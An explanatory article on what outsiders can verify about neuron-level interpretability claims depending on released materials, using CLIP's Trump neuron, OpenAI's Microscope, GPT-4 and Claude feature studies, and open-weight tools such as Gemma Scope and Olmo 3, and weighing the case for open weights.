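Tests like these require measuring a neuron's activations. Researchers outside the company that trained the model need its weights to measure how a neuron responds to pictures they choose. If the company releases only pictures of the neuron, they can judge only whether a label suits those pictures.

### What each kind of release allows

| Released material | A claim outsiders can test | A claim they still cannot test |
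|---|---|---|
| Pictures and strongest examples | The label fits the images shown | The neuron responds to other images as the label implies |
| Weights | New images activate the neuron as the label predicts, and removing the neuron changes the output | The neuron exists because of a pattern in the training data |
| Code | The procedure gives similar pictures in another model | The published pictures came from this model |
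| Training data | A pattern is common enough to explain an association | The model learned the association |
| Validation data, together with weights | A given share of the images at each activation level fit the label | The share would be the same in another collection |
| Raw labels, together with the images | A second labeller sorts the images in the same way | The images were a fair sample |

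Some of these materials are of little use alone. Someone who has the validation images (images set aside from training) but not the model's weights cannot tell which images activate the neuron. Even with a complete set of pictures, outsiders have to trust whoever produced them, because *Don't trust your eyes* showed that someone with access to a model can make its visualisations misleading.

### What OpenAI released for CLIP

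CLIP's release was relatively open. In March 2021 OpenAI published the weights of two models, RN101 and RN50x4. RN50x4 is the mid-sized model that Goh and colleagues studied most closely, and OpenAI also added all of its neurons to *Microscope*. The company was still deciding whether and how to release the larger versions.

OpenAI later released the larger CLIP models. OpenAI's *clip-vit-large-patch14*, the download page for one of them, dates the weights to about early 2022. A question on a programmers' forum, *training datasets for clip backbone models*, listed nine available CLIP models in March 2023, including RN50x16 and RN50x64, the two larger relatives of RN50x4. OpenAI had therefore delayed the larger models by about a year.

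Anyone can use the RN50x4 weights to run the comparisons missing from the study of the Trump neuron. They can also repeat the test that linked "Terrorist" with "Muslims", because it otherwise requires only images of printed words. The claim that every CLIP model has a Trump neuron was harder to check in 2021 because the largest models were unavailable.

The other materials are less complete. OpenAI's *clip-featurevis* (2021) is code for reproducing "some of the diagrams" in the article. The repository is less than 8 kilobytes, so it cannot contain the roughly 650 images that the labeller sorted for the Trump chart. Without those images and their labels, a second person cannot sort the images again and measure agreement with the first labeller.

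OpenAI also stated in CLIP's *Model Card*, a short document about the model's intended uses and limits, that it would not release the training data. The datasheet for *LAION-5B*, a later public dataset, describes CLIP's 400 million training examples as private. Outsiders therefore cannot count how often Trump, Clinton or Obama appeared in those examples, as they would need to do to test the researchers' explanation for the Trump neuron.

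### Why the validation images matter

Goh and colleagues found images for the Trump chart by searching a validation set drawn from the same distribution as the training data. The model card does not mention this set separately, and OpenAI does not seem to have made it public.

Outsiders can still pass other images through the neuron, but they may get a different chart even if the original is correct. The chart shows what share of the images at each activation level belong to each category. By Bayes' rule, the share of strongly activating images that show Trump is

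P(Trump | strong) = P(strong | Trump) × P(Trump) / P(strong).

The first factor on the right depends on how the neuron responds to pictures of Trump. The second is the share of all images that show him, which depends on the collection.

Suppose the neuron activates strongly for a fifth of all pictures of Trump and for one in 50,000 other pictures. In a collection of a million images with 1,000 of Trump, it would activate strongly for about 200 pictures of Trump and 20 others, so 91 per cent of the strong activations would come from pictures of him. If only 50 of the million images showed Trump, the counts would be about 10 and 20, and the share would fall to 33 per cent. A critic who found 33 per cent in a different collection would therefore not have refuted the published figure of more than 90 per cent.

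The units also depend on the withheld data. Goh and colleagues gave activations in standard deviations over their dataset, so an outsider checking that rainbow flags reach −4 must first estimate the standard deviation from other images. Very strong activations are rare but affect this estimate a lot, so two collections of images may give noticeably different scales. The order of the images, such as whether a flag scores below a photograph of an empty street, is easier to check because it does not depend on the scale.

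Outsiders can more easily check the researchers' second Trump chart. It compares named people using photographs from Google Images, so anyone with the weights can make a similar one. The search results will have changed since 2021, but a large difference between Trump and Steve Jobs should still appear.

### What happened to *Microscope*?

*Microscope* let readers follow a link to a neuron and check a claim about it. It also spared other researchers from making the pictures themselves, which OpenAI said could take hundreds of hours of computing on graphics processors for a whole network.

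OpenAI's original *Microscope* tool was unavailable by August 2025, according to Bocini's EPFL master's thesis, *Beyond Anecdotal Evidence* (2025). OpenAI's 2020 announcement of the tool is still on its website, with no note that the tool has closed. Links from older articles to individual neurons may therefore no longer work.

Bocini rebuilt the catalogue for the 2,560 neurons in RN50x4's last convolutional layer. For each neuron, it includes the 100 ImageNet photographs that activate it most, an optimised picture, and maps of where in each photograph the neuron is active. He could do this because OpenAI had released the weights. If OpenAI had published only the website, most of the public evidence about these neurons would have disappeared when the website did.

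The new catalogue cannot show everything that the private data could. ImageNet's standard categories are mostly animals and objects, so few of its photographs are likely to show politicians. A reader who wants to check the Trump neuron would learn more by running their own photographs through the model.

### What independent researchers learned from the weights

Bocini also scored ten RN50x4 neurons, including the Trump neuron (number 89). He measured four things for each:

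- selectivity, or how well the activation separates pictures of the labelled subject from other pictures
- causal effect, or how far CLIP's final representation of an image moves when he sets the neuron to zero or doubles its activation
- robustness, or how little the activation changes when he adds noise, shuffles parts of the image or makes small adversarial changes
- human recognition, or how often people name the labelled subject when they see pictures that activate the neuron.

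All ten neurons scored at least 0.999 out of 1 for selectivity, so this measure does not distinguish between them. Their other scores varied widely. The Trump neuron scored 0.279 for causal effect, the second highest of the ten, and 0.239 for robustness. It clearly separates pictures of Trump from others, which independently supports the top of the range in the 2021 study. Bocini did not test the pictures of black and gay rights that gave negative activations.

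His results for artificial images are directly relevant to feature visualisation. He made images that activated each neuron very strongly and mixed them with photographs in an online test. The 110 participants wrote two nouns for each picture. For the Trump neuron, participants recognised Trump in 64 to 66 per cent of the noisy, shuffled and adversarial pictures but in none of the artificial ones, even though the artificial ones produced the highest activations.

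This result applies to images made with few constraints. Bocini kept the pixel values within the normal range and shifted the image slightly every four steps, but added no strong penalty for roughness. He made one smoother picture of each neuron with the Lucid library, and noted that such pictures are easier to interpret but often activate the neuron less. The participants did not rate the smoother pictures, so the experiment cannot show whether people would recognise Trump in them.

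The human scores also depend on how a program marked the answers. Someone who writes "dog" for the "puppies" neuron gets credit only if the program's list of synonyms includes it. That neuron had the lowest score, 0.204, although people seldom have trouble recognising a puppy. Bocini also chose neurons with high selectivity, some from earlier publications, rather than a random sample.

Readers can check part of Bocini's thesis without running the model, because it includes his scores. He reports a rank correlation of −0.76 between causal effect and robustness, and interprets it as a trade-off. But the ten pairs of scores in his table give a rank correlation of about 0.02. The ordinary correlation in his appendix, −0.13, matches the table. The trade-off therefore appears to be a mistake, which readers could not have found if he had published only the conclusion.

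Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt also used public weights, those of ViT-B/32, a CLIP model with a different design, to study how each neuron affects the model's output. Their 2024 paper, *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP*, was presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2025. A neuron's direct contribution is negligible, and removing one neuron reveals little because others encode the same concept. The researchers therefore traced each neuron's signal to the output through the later attention heads, which combine information from different parts of an image.

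For any one neuron, the contribution along this path was significant in less than 2 per cent of images. When the researchers replaced these contributions with their averages for every neuron in layer 9, accuracy on ImageNet photographs fell to 29.6 per cent. When they instead averaged the activations themselves and let the later layers respond, accuracy fell only to 52.3 per cent, because those layers partly compensated. A catalogue of pictures could not have revealed this, because it records only what activates a neuron and not how the network uses that activation.

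CLIP represents images and text in the same space, which let the researchers describe each neuron in words. They approximated its effect on the output by a single direction r and wrote this direction as a weighted sum:

r ≈ γ₁t₁ + γ₂t₂ + … + γₘtₘ

Each t is the direction for a word or phrase from a long list, and each γ is its weight. For neuron 2914 in layer 9, the main phrases included ones describing a stretch limousine and a pinstriped suit. A list of common words gave "motorhome", "yacht" and "cabriolet" instead.

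Gandelsman and colleagues conclude that each neuron corresponds to several concepts, many of them unrelated. Their method makes this result likely, because a sum of up to 128 phrases will contain several concepts even if the neuron has one main meaning. Their stronger evidence is that they used the descriptions to generate images that misled CLIP at a significant rate. These images contained things that share neurons with the wrong answer. Goh and colleagues had called only 18 per cent of their sample polysemantic, but they studied another model and judged the neurons by eye, so the two results do not contradict each other.

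### GPT-4, Claude and open language models

Later studies of commercial language models gave outsiders less material to check. In June 2024 OpenAI announced that it had used sparse autoencoders to find 16 million features in GPT-4. It released a paper, code and an online viewer, but not GPT-4's weights. The programmer Simon Willison quoted the viewer's notice on his weblog: "Only 65536 features available", which is about 0.4 per cent of the total.

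If OpenAI chose the 65,536 features at random, the estimated share of interpretable features has a margin of error of at most 0.4 percentage points. But the notice did not explain how the company chose them, so readers cannot tell whether the result applies to the other features.

The viewer also showed activations on The Pile, a public collection of text, instead of GPT-4's training data. Readers can consult The Pile, but a feature's strongest examples there may differ from those in the training data. The study of BERT's "interpretability illusion" found such differences between other collections.

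Willison found a feature that seemed to combine God's approval, telling a doctor about prescriptions, and passing information to the Admiralty. Perhaps it responds to reporting something to an authority. Without the weights, readers can only look at more of OpenAI's examples, whereas access to them would let readers test this idea in minutes by writing a sentence about a pupil informing a headteacher and checking whether the feature activates.

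Anthropic has described features in its Claude models without releasing the weights. In May 2024 it reported finding millions of features in Claude 3 Sonnet. Two papers in March 2025 traced how Claude produces some of its answers. A study that October found features that respond to eyes in ordinary prose, in drawings made of typed characters and in code for graphics. Its researchers also turned a smiling face into a frowning one by applying a negative value to a "smile" feature.

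Anthropic once let the public try an altered model, "Golden Gate Claude", for about 24 hours in May 2024. The company had strengthened a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in the model. Willison asked it for a recipe for chocolate-covered pretzels and got one that included bridge bricks and seawater. Users could confirm that the model kept bringing up the bridge, but not that the feature was the cause, because a hidden instruction to keep mentioning the bridge might have produced similar answers.

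Outsiders can fully test such claims on language models with open weights. Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope and Gemma Scope 2 provide autoencoders for the company's Gemma 2 and Gemma 3 models. Neuronpedia hosts them, and visitors can enter their own text, see which features it activates and adjust a feature to see how the model's answer changes. In October 2026 the site let visitors search over 50 million features and other directions.

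The Allen Institute for AI went further with Olmo 3, releasing the training data and intermediate versions of the model as well as the final weights. Neuronpedia hosts autoencoders for the model too. An outsider could find a feature that links a religion with violence, measure what activates it, and search the training data for the source of the association.

| Study or resource | What readers can look at | Open weights | Open training data | Can outsiders test new inputs? |
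|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP RN50x4 | Pictures and examples for every neuron, now in a rebuilt catalogue | Yes | No | Yes |
| GPT-4 features | 65,536 features, with examples from public text | No | No | No |
| Claude studies | Features and diagrams that Anthropic published | No | No | Only the altered model's answers, for about a day |
| Gemma Scope | Features on Neuronpedia | Yes | No | Yes |
| Olmo 3 | Features on Neuronpedia | Yes | Yes | Yes |

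### The scientific case for open weights

In *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?*, Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026) argue that outsiders cannot study the internal mechanisms of a closed model at all. They use "closed model" to mean a system that takes in text and returns text, with everything in between hidden.

- Versions change. A company may update a model without announcing it, or withdraw it. In one test of whether numbers were prime, results differed by up to 60 per cent between the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.
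- Other components affect the answers. A chat service may add hidden instructions, filters or web searches, so users cannot tell which behaviour comes from the language model itself.
- The company withholds information. Users see the text but not the activations, and usually not the probabilities of the words the model could have chosen instead.

Users could test Golden Gate Claude for only a day. They could not see the feature they were supposed to be testing, and a hidden instruction could have produced the same behaviour.

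Open weights solve the first two problems, because a researcher can keep a copy and run the model without the surrounding service. They only partly solve the third. Michaelov and colleagues conclude that open weights are "sometimes" enough to study a model's mechanisms. Explaining where a mechanism came from may also require the training data, intermediate versions of the model or several training runs.

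Some critics accept closed models for certain purposes. If a closed model produces a mathematical proof, readers can check the proof without knowing anything about the model. But readers can't verify from a picture of a neuron which neuron it came from or how that neuron responds to anything else.

A company's own researchers have the weights and can run every test in the first table, so their claims about Claude or GPT-4 may well be correct, but outsiders have to take those claims on trust. Outsiders could check OpenAI's labels for GPT-2 XL because the model's weights were public, and Huang and colleagues showed that many of the best-scoring labels were inaccurate.

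### Why companies withhold material

Michaelov and colleagues attribute much of the secrecy to competition. Language models used to be mainly research objects, but companies now sell them to hundreds of millions of people. A company that publishes its weights or training methods also gives them to its rivals. Competition is an understandable reason for keeping weights private, but it does not make claims about them more credible.

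Another concern is that people could misuse published weights. OpenAI ruled out surveillance and facial recognition as uses of CLIP in its model card, and said any untested deployment could be harmful. In the company's tests, CLIP put faces into a dataset's racial categories with about 93 per cent accuracy. Once the weights are public, a company cannot take them back or easily stop people from using them in these ways.

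Knowledge of a model's neurons can also help an attacker, as Gandelsman and colleagues showed when they used their descriptions of neurons to mass-produce misleading images. Bocini acknowledges this risk but thinks the benefits for safety research outweigh it. Keeping the weights private would not have prevented every attack on CLIP, because Goh and colleagues fooled the model by sticking handwritten labels on objects, which requires no access to its neurons.

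The risk of misuse is a stronger reason to withhold weights than to withhold other materials. The labeller's decisions about 650 images would hardly help anyone build a surveillance system. Some of the images may raise privacy or copyright questions, but OpenAI could have published each image's category and activation without the image. Readers could then have recalculated the chart, though they could not have sorted the images again.

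OpenAI's stated reason for withholding CLIP's training data is less convincing. The company wrote that it did not want the dataset used as the basis for a commercial or deployed model. But someone building a product can start from the released weights, which is much easier than training a new model. *OpenAI CLIP ViT-L/14@336px checkpoint (mirror)*, a page for an unofficial copy of one CLIP model, notes that OpenAI's repository has an MIT licence, which allows commercial use, although no separate licence covers the weights. Privacy or copyright might be better reasons, since much of the data came from crawling the web, but the model card does not give them.

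### Options between open and closed

Outsiders can examine a model without downloading it. The National Deep Inference Fabric in the United States and a similar European service give researchers free remote access to the activations of open models, which helps those who lack powerful computers. A company could offer supervised access to a closed model in much the same way. Outsiders would submit images or text, and the company would return the activations but keep the weights. It would have to keep the same version available, as Michaelov and colleagues recommend, and let outsiders publish unfavourable results.

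A simpler option is to publish every neuron's activations on a public collection of images. For the 2,560 neurons in the CLIP layer and 50,000 images, this would be 128 million numbers, or about 256 megabytes at two bytes each. Readers could then test any label against weak and moderate activations as well as the strongest ones. They could not test altered photographs or remove a neuron. They would also have to trust the company's numbers, although an auditor with access to the model could check a random sample.

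Companies can also demonstrate a method on an open model. Neuronpedia hosts an autoencoder that OpenAI trained for GPT-2 small and several of Anthropic's recent tools, including its natural-language autoencoders. In October 2026 the site listed only models with open weights, and none was a Claude model. If outsiders find that a tool works on Gemma or Qwen, they have more reason to take its results on Claude seriously. They still have not checked any particular claim about a feature in Claude, and Claude may have learned different things from those models.

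Other researchers have repeated CLIP's training. Schuhmann (2022) describes LAION-5B, a public collection of more than five billion images with text, and *Large Scale OpenCLIP* announced CLIP-style models with public weights, trained on part of that collection. Researchers could look for a Trump neuron in these models and count the pictures of him in the data. This would test whether such neurons form independently better than comparing several OpenAI models would. The test would still not be fully independent, because LAION's creators used an existing CLIP model to choose which images to keep.
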